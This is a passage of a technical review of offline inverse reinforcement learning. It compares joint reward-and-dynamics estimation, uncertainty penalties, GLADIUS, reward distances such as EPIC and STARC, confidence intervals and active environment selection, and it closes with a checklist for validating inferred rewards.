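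1. Improve the policy and the soft values under the current reward and transition model.
2. Take one gradient step on the reward, raising it along the trajectories that start with the demonstrator's action and lowering it along the others.
3. Take 50 gradient steps on the transition model, using both the simulated trajectories and the recorded transitions.

SERD solves the whole decision problem each time, but the learner here only improves the policy somewhat and relies on the reward changing slowly enough for the policy to keep up. The simulated trajectories for the reward update are also only 40 steps long, which covers a third of the total discounted weight when γ = 0.99.

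### The weight on recorded transitions

The method maximises the average over all logged steps of

log π(a|s) + λ log P(s'|s,a)

where P is the believed transition model and π is the soft policy of a demonstrator who plans with it. The user sets λ according to how accurate they think the demonstrator's beliefs are. With λ = 0 the recorded transitions don't count, and λ = 1 gives SERD's likelihood with one shared transition model.

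The misinformed demonstrator discussed earlier believes that b leads to state 2 with probability 1/3, but the real probability is 2/3. One shared model gave an estimate of 0.52. With λ = 0.1 the estimate is 0.37, and with λ = 10 it is 0.65.

Herman's divergence penalty covers every state and action, including actions missing from the log, so a large weight fixes the whole model. In the method of Wei and colleagues, λ multiplies only the recorded transitions, so it does not constrain the predicted outcome of an action that nobody took, no matter how large λ is. The observed choices determine that prediction instead, and Wei and colleagues show in which direction the choices shift it.

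By the soft Bellman equations, log π(a|s) equals R(s,a) plus γ times the average of V(s'), minus V(s). Now discount these terms and add them up along a demonstration. If λ is large, the model is accurate for the recorded steps, so on average the γV(s') from each step cancels the −V(s) from the next. What remains is

(discounted reward of the demonstration) − V(s₀)

The transition model affects only V(s₀), the highest total of reward and entropy bonus expected under the learner's own model. The learner therefore maximises the likelihood by making V(s₀) as low as the recorded transitions allow, which it does by predicting bad outcomes for actions outside the data. A policy planned with this model stays close to the demonstrations.

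For example, suppose the demonstrator in the two-state process always chooses a, and the reward is −1 in state 1 and +1 in state 2. Lowering P(2|1,b) from 0.5 to 0 lowers V(1) from 7.93 to 7.42 and raises the predicted share of a from 58% to 82%, so the learner estimates this probability as zero. But a strictly optimal demonstrator would make the same choices for any value from 0 to 2/3. Zero is the worst case in this range, so it is a sensible assumption for a cautious planner, but the demonstrator's choices don't establish that b never leads to state 2.

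The same would happen with the carpet. A model fitted this way might predict that the robot gets stuck on it forever, when the carpet only slows it down. The robot would correctly take the detour, but if someone blocked the detour, it might not cross the carpet at all.

When λ is small, the demonstrator's choices can outweigh even the recorded transitions. The learned dynamics then overestimate how well the demonstrated actions work, so that in the learned model these actions seem to jump towards the goal.

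Wei and colleagues also designed a simpler algorithm for large λ. Its dynamics update only lowers the values that the learner's own policy reaches, while still fitting the recorded transitions. It therefore needs only one simulated trajectory per state.

### Tests on a grid and on simulated robots

Wei and colleagues first tested the effect of λ on a deterministic 5-by-5 grid, where a demonstrator travels from the lower left corner to the upper right. The learner had 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. Each cell's reward is the logarithm of a probability, and the 25 probabilities add up to one. The true reward places all the probability on the goal. The table shows how much probability each method placed on the goal and its two neighbours.

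| Method | Goal | Goal and its two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage estimation | 36% | 39% |
| Joint estimation, λ = 0.001 | 21% | 39% |
| Joint estimation, λ = 0.5 | 43% | 91% |
| Joint estimation, λ = 10 | 41% | 89% |

In simulations of 100 trajectories per learned model, diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow, were much more common with two-stage estimation and with λ = 0.001 than with the larger values of λ. The two-stage model's diagonal moves went in all directions, while those with λ = 0.001 tended to go towards the goal, as the analysis predicts.

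Wei and colleagues describe λ = 0.001 as roughly equivalent to SERD. This comparison fits only the version of SERD that uses separate models for the demonstrator's beliefs and the real dynamics. When the two share one model, the recorded transitions have a weight of 1.

The larger tests used three robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. The learner had 10 expert demonstrations for the reward and a separate dataset for the transitions. This dataset came from a moderately good policy, was collected while training such a policy, or mixed moderate and expert behaviour, which made nine combinations of robot and dataset.

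The better of the two joint algorithms came first in six of the nine settings and very close to first in two others. In the ninth, HalfCheetah with the training data, a two-stage method was clearly better. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced that method, and its four authors also worked on the joint method. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training data covered too little of the expert's behaviour, which made the joint method's model too pessimistic.

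One weakness of the comparison is that Wei and colleagues took the rivals' scores from the earlier paper, where the results are for 5,000 expert demonstrations rather than 10 trajectories. If each demonstration is a single step, 5,000 of them amount to about five full-length runs, so the methods may not have had the same amount of expert data.

Training was also unstable. The full algorithm's performance alternated between near-optimal and mediocre, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the noisy signal from comparing two simulated trajectories and to changing the dynamics during training. They presented the method as a way to avoid designing a penalty for uncertainty, but it is sensitive to how the dynamics update weights the choices relative to the recorded transitions. The weights were 0.01 for the choices and 1 for the transitions, so λ was 100. With much smaller weights on the choices,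 the policy exploited errors in the model. In theory, even a tiny weight should produce pessimism outside the data, but training probably ends before it has much effect.

The scores measure how much reward the learned policy collected on the original task, so they are better evidence of good imitation than of accurate inference. The experts were agents trained in the same simulator. None of the tests shows whether the method can recover a demonstrator's false beliefs when the states are continuous.

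### A bound on lost performance

Wei and colleagues prove that the learner's total discounted reward in the real environment differs from the demonstrator's by at most

(policy error) / (1 − γ) + γ(C + 1)R_max / (1 − γ)² × √(2 × divergence)

The policy error is the average of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrator's choices. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and learned transitions, averaged over the state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits. R_max is the largest absolute reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions. C is an upper bound on the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the demonstrator's for any state-action pair.

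The dynamics term in Wei and colleagues' bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), but only with the square root of the divergence. For small errors, the divergence is roughly proportional to the squared error in the probabilities, so the bound is roughly linear in that error, like Viano and colleagues' bound. Wei and colleagues' description of their bound as quadratic in the dynamics error is therefore misleading.

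With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and C = 1, the square root is multiplied by 19,800. Total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100, so the bound is uninformative unless the divergence is below about 0.00005, which is the divergence between a 50% and a 50.5% chance.

The policy term is also loose. If the demonstrator chooses evenly between two actions, the policy error is 0.69 even when the learner copies the demonstrator perfectly, and with γ = 0.99 this adds 69 to the bound. If the learner goes somewhere the demonstrator never goes, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Pessimistic dynamics help because they keep the learner near the demonstrations.

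### Penalising uncertainty in a fixed model

Zeng and colleagues achieve similar caution with two-stage estimation. The learner fits several neural networks to the transition data and then leaves them unchanged. While inferring the reward, it adds a penalty U(s,a), which is zero or negative and grows with the uncertainty of the networks' predictions:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + U(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

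In one version, the penalty is the largest spread any of the networks predicts for the next state. The learner looks for the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions most likely under the resulting soft policy.

The penalty keeps the policy out of unfamiliar regions, but it can distort the inferred reward. It reflects the learner's uncertainty about what an action does, which the demonstrator may not share. Suppose the learner has seen fewer motorway trips than back-road trips and penalises the motorway by 0.5 more. The log odds of 1.10 must then equal the difference in reward plus 0.5 plus the 0.72 from the transitions. The driver now seems to like the motorway by 0.12, whereas the same data implied a dislike of 0.38 without the penalty. Anyone who later collects more data and removes the penalty should therefore infer the reward again.

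Zeng and colleagues prove that the transition model needs to be accurate only for the state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits. The number of transitions needed grows with the number of these pairs and the number of visited states, and halving the error requires about four times as many transitions. Under a soft policy, however, these pairs include every action in every state that the demonstrator reaches. The learner therefore needs data even on actions that the demonstrator rarely takes, though not on states that the demonstrator never reaches.

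If the reward is a weighted sum of features, Zeng and colleagues also show that the algorithm can't get stuck at a poor solution. For neural-network rewards, they prove only that the gradient approaches zero. Both guarantees concern how well the estimated reward explains the demonstrator's choices, not whether it is the demonstrator's actual reward.

On HalfCheetah with the mixed moderate-and-expert data, Zeng and colleagues' method achieved a reward of 11,231, compared with 12,175 for the expert and 4,472 for behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without a reward or transition model. But on Hopper with the moderate data, the method achieved 2,453 and behavioural cloning 2,801. Zeng and colleagues also used a reward learned from one dataset to train a policy on another, and the policy performed similarly. This shows that the reward is useful beyond the data that produced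 it, although the robots' physics stayed the same.

In *CLARE*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the caution into the reward. Their learner also starts by fitting a transition model. It then raises the reward on the demonstrator's steps and on other recorded steps where the model seems reliable, and lowers it on steps that its own policy generates in simulation. If the model is too uncertain about one of the demonstrator's steps, the learner cancels the increase for that step. The user sets this uncertainty threshold, and the best value differs between tasks.

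The resulting reward mixes the demonstrator's preferences with the learner's uncertainty, so it has the same problem as the penalty. But CLARE can work with very little data. With 5,000 expert steps and 5,000 random ones, it scored 2,874 on Walker2d, while a baseline that combined maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a standard offline planner scored −525.

But in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, CLARE scored only 237 on Walker2d with the moderate data, while their own method scored 3,989. They explain that when expert steps are a small part of the data, CLARE imitates the whole mixture. In the main tests by Yue and colleagues, at least half of the steps came from the expert. Each group's method did best in most of that group's tests, so the ranking probably depends heavily on the mix of data.

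### Inferring the reward without a transition model

The reward formula R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s') uses the transition probabilities only to calculate the average value of the next state. In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) train a neural network to predict this average directly, so the learner does not need to estimate the probability of each next state.

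These methods assume that the demonstrator follows a soft policy with a known discount factor and plans with the real transitions. They also require a known reward for an anchor action in every state. A second network represents Q, and the learner trains it to meet two conditions. The soft policy calculated from Q must match the observed choices, which fixes the differences between the actions' Q-values in each state. For the anchor action, Q must equal the known reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, which fixes the overall level of the Q-values.

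Checking the anchor condition against single recorded outcomes can produce a large squared error even when the condition holds. Suppose the driver's motorway is the anchor, with a known reward of −1. Its soft value of 1.70 satisfies the condition on average, but the error is −1 + 0.9 × 4 − 1.70 = 0.9 when the driver arrives on time and −0.9 when the driver is late. The squared error is therefore 0.81 every morning, although the true error is zero.

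This excess is γ² times the variance of the next state's value. A learner that minimised the squared errors could reduce them by underestimating how bad lateness is. Kang and colleagues correct for this with the network that predicts the average next value, which is 3 for the motorway. The learner subtracts γ² times the squared difference between the actual next value and this prediction. This amount is also 0.81, so the error becomes zero. Once both networks are trained, the reward is Q minus γ times the predicted average, or 1.70 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.

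The algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates gradient steps between the two networks. Kang and colleagues prove that it converges to the correct Q if the network can represent it and a technical condition holds. Linear models with sufficiently varied features satisfy this condition, as do very wide neural networks with high probability. The statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.

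GLADIUS was tested on a simulated version of Rust's bus problem. In each period, a manager either replaces the engine, at a cost of 5, or pays a maintenance cost equal to the current mileage, which runs from 1 to 20. The table shows the average percentage error in the inferred rewards. Rust's method and that of Zeng and colleagues had an advantage because they were given the true transition probabilities and the linear form of the reward.

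| Buses observed for 100 periods | Rust's method | Zeng and colleagues | GLADIUS | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62% | 3.62% | 3.44% | 80.55% |
| 1,000 | 0.71% | 0.64% | 0.52% | 72.17% |
| 5,000 | 0.40% | 0.43% | 0.12% | 46.45% |

GLADIUS surprisingly did better than methods that were given more information. Kang and colleagues explain that the manager replaces engines early, so most of the data, and therefore most of the score, comes from low mileages. With 1,000 buses, about 70% of the maintenance decisions they list were at a mileage of 1, where GLADIUS was almost exactly right. At a mileage of 10, which never occurred in those data, it estimated a reward of −9.36 instead of −10, while the other two methods were within about 0.13. So GLADIUS is very accurate at mileages that occur in the data, but methods with the right functional form are more accurate at mileages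 that don't.

Kang and colleagues then expanded the state with noise variables that affected neither the rewards nor the mileage. With 100 of them, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible states, too many for a method that has to list them, but the error was still only 11.35%. This result shows that GLADIUS can filter out irrelevant variables, but it doesn't show that the method can handle complicated dynamics.

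In the lecture note, Kang writes that GLADIUS is the only modern method reviewed that uses a single gradient-based objective, is guaranteed to converge with nonlinear models, recovers rewards for each state and action under random transitions, and does not require estimating the transitions. Kang describes the method of Zeng and colleagues as essentially an older two-step econometric estimator with neural networks and a penalty for uncertainty. It therefore still has to estimate transitions in high dimensions, which takes a lot of data.

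That criticism is fair, but Kang is also the first author of the GLADIUS paper, so the comparison isn't independent. GLADIUS's advantages also depend on assuming a reward for the anchor action, which can't be checked against the demonstrations. The GLADIUS paper's table of methods includes CLARE and the method of Zeng and colleagues, but no joint estimator.

GLADIUS also can't detect false beliefs, because it assumes that the demonstrator expected the recorded outcomes. With the misinformed demonstrator in the two-state process and action a as the anchor, GLADIUS would find that a and b work equally well and estimate that b's reward is 0.68 lower than a's. Joint estimation with a small λ could instead attribute the choices to a false belief, but only if other assumptions restrict the reward.

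Some methods without a transition model have a more modest aim. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) gives a state and action a high reward if the demonstrator's trajectories often pass through similar ones. It estimates the discounted total of each feature that the demonstrator goes on to encounter, and uses the norm of the vector of these totals as the reward. It also trains the network to give lower rewards to noisy copies of recorded steps, so that the policy stays near the demonstrations.

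This is useful for training a policy from demonstrations that contain no rewards, but it doesn't separate the demonstrator's goals from the route taken to reach them. The carpet robot would get a high reward for following the detour even after the owner took the carpet away.

GLADIUS aims to recover the demonstrator's reward, but only in states that the demonstrator reaches. To predict the effect of a new motorway toll, an analyst can change the inferred reward and compute a new policy directly from the recorded transitions. If the motorway gets a new lane, however, the recorded transitions no longer apply. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst then has to estimate a transition model, add the change to it, and plan with the result.

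## Checking the estimates and choosing what data to collect next

The usual way to check a fitted model is to set aside some demonstrations and see how well the model predicts them. With joint estimation, this test can't distinguish between rival explanations that predict the same choices. In the two-state process, a demonstrator that wants state 2 (c = 1, with P(2|1,b) = 0.33) and one that wants state 1 (c = −1, with P(2|1,b) = 0.89) both choose a 66.4% of the time, so held-out choices have the same likelihood under both explanations, however many are collected.

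The test is still worth running because it detects overfitting and badly wrong choice rules, but choosing between members of the identified set requires a different kind of evidence.

### Tests that separate rival explanations

Running the estimation from several starting points can show whether more than one explanation fits the data. Agreement between the runs is only weak evidence that there is just one, because the starting points may all lead to the same explanation even if others exist. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and argue that larger groups are more likely to be correct. That argument doesn't apply to restarts of a single method, because the size of a group then depends mostly on how the analyst picked the starting points.

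Observing the demonstrator after a known change to the transitions can distinguish the two explanations. For example, if action a is changed so that it always leads to state 2, and the demonstrator knows this, the explanations predict the shares of 73% and 43% calculated earlier. About ten choices are enough to separate these shares by two standard errors, whereas the earlier test, based on the second-to-last decision, needed nearly 900. A one-time bonus for choosing action a wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same response.

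The two explanations also differ on where b leads, so someone could test them by trying b. Suppose they try it five times and accept the second explanation if at least four tries reach state 2. They will be wrong about 5% of the time if the first explanation is true and 10% of the time if the second is. This works only if the demonstrator knows where b leads, because the tries show the real transitions, not the demonstrator's beliefs about them.

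Asking the demonstrator what b does avoids this problem, because the answer describes the demonstrator's belief directly. The answer doesn't have to be precise. c must be positive if the demonstrator thinks b is less likely than a to lead to state 2, and negative if it thinks b is more likely to. Similarly, the owner of the carpet could easily say whether the robot drives more slowly on it, though probably not by how much.

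### Measuring the distance between rewards

Two runs can return rewards that look different but differ only by shaping. In the two-state process with P(2|1,b) = 1/3, the original reward is −1 for either action in state 1 and +1 in state 2. The reward log π(a|s) is −0.41 for action a and −1.09 for action b in state 1, and 0 in state 2. Both rewards explain the demonstrator's choices perfectly, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

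Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to handle this. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, with actions and next states drawn from fixed distributions, and M is the average of m over all states. When shaping changes a transition's reward, it also changes these averages, and the changes cancel in the standard form. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

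EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities. It removes shaping that depends on the next state actually reached, but the shaping in the two-state example uses the average over next states. With all transitions weighted equally, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.31.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that do use the transition probabilities. One version replaces each reward with the advantage of each action, which is how much more total reward the agent collects by taking that action once and then acting randomly than by acting randomly from the start. Both rewards in the example give advantages of +0.55 for a, −0.55 for b and 0 in state 2. The method then divides the advantages by their overall size, and the distance between the two rewards is 0 on a scale from 0 to 2. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies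 in the same order.

That result holds for one set of transitions. If b instead leads to state 2 with probability 0.9, the original reward favours b while log π still favours a, and the distance becomes 2. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using the transitions of the environment where the reward will be applied. They don't consider this requirement a serious limitation, because a reinforcement learner can sample transitions. But an analyst who has only a log can't sample actions the demonstrator avoided, so they should compute the distance under each transition model that fits the data.

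EPIC and STARC both ignore the scale of the reward, but scale affects how consistently a soft demonstrator chooses. If action a always leads to state 2, the STARC distance between the two rewards is still 0, but the demonstrator's predicted probability of choosing action a is 73% under one reward and 66% under the other. An analyst who wants to predict behaviour should also compare the predicted choices.

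A learned reward can be wrong even when the policy trained alongside it performs well, as a test by Gleave and colleagues shows. In a maze, two rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning had EPIC distances of 0.57 and 0.78 from the true reward. The policies trained alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). But policies trained from scratch on the same two rewards scored −27 and −31. A reward from another method, with a distance of 0.04, led to good policies even after the researchers moved a wall.

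The result also depends on which transitions the analyst includes. Gleave and colleagues built a deceptive reward with a large bonus in a remote part of the maze. Its distance from the true reward was 0.02 when the transitions came from random movement, which rarely reached that part, and 0.40 when they came from a mixture of random and expert movement. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values may be inaccurate.

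Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the reward lost by optimising the wrong function, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. But in a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped copy of it, when the true distance was 0. They explain that noise in their estimate always increases the distance. Comparing a reward function with a shaped copy of itself can therefore help show how much of an estimated distance is noise.

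### Scoring a reward against the demonstrations

These distances compare two rewards, but Lazzati and colleagues score a single reward against the demonstrations. Their score is the largest total any policy could collect under that reward minus the total the demonstrator's policy collects under it. In their example, someone chooses a muffin over a cake. If the reward for the cake is 1, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin gives a score of 0.01, and a reward of 0 for the muffin gives a score of 1. Methods that require the demonstrator to be exactly optimal reject both, although the first is nearly right.

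The score is useful for testing a specific hypothesis, such as that the robot's owner cares only about delivery time, but not for selecting a reward, because a reward of zero everywhere gets a perfect score of 0. In the two-state process, using discounted totals, the explanation with c = 1 scores 0.48 and the one with c = −1 scores 0.25, so the second scores slightly better even if the first is true. Neither score is 0, since a soft demonstrator sometimes takes the worse action. For suboptimal demonstrators, Lazzati and colleagues accept rewards whose scores fall within a range chosen in advance.

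To compute the largest possible total, the learner must know where the avoided actions lead. It can learn this by exploring in the online version of the method, but in the offline version it has only a fixed set of transitions. Lazzati and colleagues show that the definition must account for what those transitions don't cover in the offline case.

Suppose the demonstrator always chooses a, so the log has no outcomes of b. With c = 1, the score is 0 if b leads to state 2 at most two-thirds of the time, but 0.86 if it always does. With c = −1, the score could be from 0 to 17.1, depending on where b leads. Data from a second policy that takes b, such as moving a robot at random, would narrow both ranges without new demonstrations.

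### What a confidence interval covers

A fitted reward also has sampling error. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus construct confidence intervals without assuming a functional form for the reward. They use log π(a|s) as a stand-in for the reward. The two differ by shaping, which changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the difference between two policies' values stays the same.

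In the two-state process with P(2|1,b) = 1/3, always choosing a is worth 7.14 under the original reward and always choosing b is worth 5.00. With log π as the reward, the values are −0.58 and −2.73. The difference is 2.14 in both cases, so an analyst can estimate it without resolving the shaping ambiguity. To give an interval for the reward itself, the analyst needs a further assumption, such as an anchor action.

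Flexible estimates of the policy and values can bias the result, so van der Laan and colleagues add a correction calculated from the observed choices and transitions. In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated value of a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. For an agent that adapts its behaviour to new conditions, the intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 2,500 trajectories and 94% with 10,000.

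The intervals cover sampling error in the estimated policy and transitions. They assume that the demonstrator follows a soft policy, plans with the real transitions and has a known discount factor, and that every action has a probability safely above zero in every state. They don't cover the ambiguity between what the demonstrator wants and what it believes about the transitions. For example, with c = −1 and P(2|1,b) = 0.89, the difference between always choosing a and always choosing b is 0.63, not 2.14. If the log doesn't record where b leads, an interval calculated from either transition model will be too narrow.

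A reanalysis of 731 episodes of illness shows how much the discount factor can change an estimated reward. Each day, employed people decided whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The anchor action, working without seeing a doctor, had a reward of zero. At the start of an illness, the estimated reward for staying home without seeing a doctor was 0.18 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.43) with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.86 (0.35 to 1.37) with a discount factor of 0.99. Each interval is valid only if its discount factor is right.

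Other conclusions were more stable. Preventing doctor visits for the first three days reduced the discounted number of visits by about 0.23 with every discount factor tested. It also raised the estimated value of people's behaviour by about 0.4, but this value leaves out the random shocks that make people prefer a visit on some days, so the increase doesn't show that they would be better off.

### Demonstrations in several environments

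Cao and colleagues' result for demonstrations under two known transition models uses the earlier formula that gives the reward in terms of the policy, the values and the transitions. These three differ between the environments, but the reward is the same. Setting the two versions of the formula equal eliminates the reward and leaves one equation for each state and action. On the 20-by-20 grid, this gives 2,000 equations for 800 unknown values. If the transition models differ enough, the reward is determined up to a constant.

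In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues cite a similar result by Rolland and colleagues (2022). They note that both results require that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy and that the environments are well covered.

If the transitions are unknown, the learner can't eliminate the unknowns this way, because the equations contain products of unknown probabilities and unknown values. The new environment may also add more unknowns than equations. A change with a known effect avoids this. For example, altering a, as described above, adds no unknowns because the demonstrator's belief about b stays the same. That one change is enough if the reward depends only on the state. If b may also have its own reward, there are three unknowns and only two observed shares, so the learner needs at least one more change.

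### Choosing where to observe next

Villin and colleagues developed a method to choose which environment to observe next. The learner has a list of environments with known transitions and can request demonstrations in any of them. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, the method calculates how much the soft policy would change if the weights changed. If a change in the weights amounts to shaping in an environment, the policy there stays the same, so demonstrations from that environment provide no information about that change.

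During a warm-up phase, the learner observes each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where it would learn the most about the combinations of weights that are still uncertain.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the loss from planning with the inferred reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This holds for every environment on the list, and a longer list affects the length of the warm-up but not the rate. In an environment that isn't on the list, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner collects, because behaviour there may depend on parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal.

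The benefit of active selection depends on how the environments differ. In one experiment, the learner received 100 demonstrations from ten random environments, and the researchers tested the inferred reward in 1,000 new ones. When some of the ten were much more distinctive than others, the worst-case loss was 0.136 with active selection and 0.196 when the learner took the environments in turn. When all ten were about equally different from each other, the losses were 0.029 with active selection and 0.032 without it.

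In a test with 100 random mazes, active selection without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. However, the guarantee doesn't cover this version, and the version with a warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with it. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator moved at random in these mazes, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally rewarding.

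The proof allows the demonstrator to be slightly noisier or more consistent than the learner assumes, but this introduces an error that more data can't remove. The proof also assumes that a single reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment, which is generally not true if the demonstrator has false beliefs about the transitions.

When the transitions are unknown, an analyst can use a cruder version of the same idea. They keep every explanation that fits the data, list the experiments they have the resources to run, and choose the one for which the explanations' predictions differ most relative to the resources it requires.

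### A checklist

These tests are ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. An analyst can stop when all the remaining explanations lead to the same answer to the question of interest.

| | Test | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change one parameter slightly, solve the problem again and compare the result with the gradient | A mistake in the gradient calculation |
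| 2 | Predict held-out choices in the same environment | Overfitting or a badly wrong choice rule |
| 3 | Predict recorded outcomes, including totals such as the arrival times in Herman's hallway test | A transition model distorted to fit the choices |
| 4 | Restart from different rewards and transition models | Several equally good explanations, or a search that stopped too early |
| 5 | Fit believed and real transitions separately where the log records outcomes | False beliefs about actions in the log |
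| 6 | Compute confidence intervals, then repeat with other discount factors and anchor rewards | Too little data, or a conclusion that depends on one assumption |
| 7 | Compare the remaining explanations under the transitions where the reward will be used | Rewards that agree in the original environment but not in the new one |
| 8 | Ask the demonstrator what the avoided actions do | Wrongly inferred beliefs |
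| 9 | Try the avoided actions, if this is safe | Wrong estimates of the real transitions |
| 10 | Predict the demonstrator's choices after a known change, then observe them | A reward that only restates past behaviour, or one with the wrong sign |
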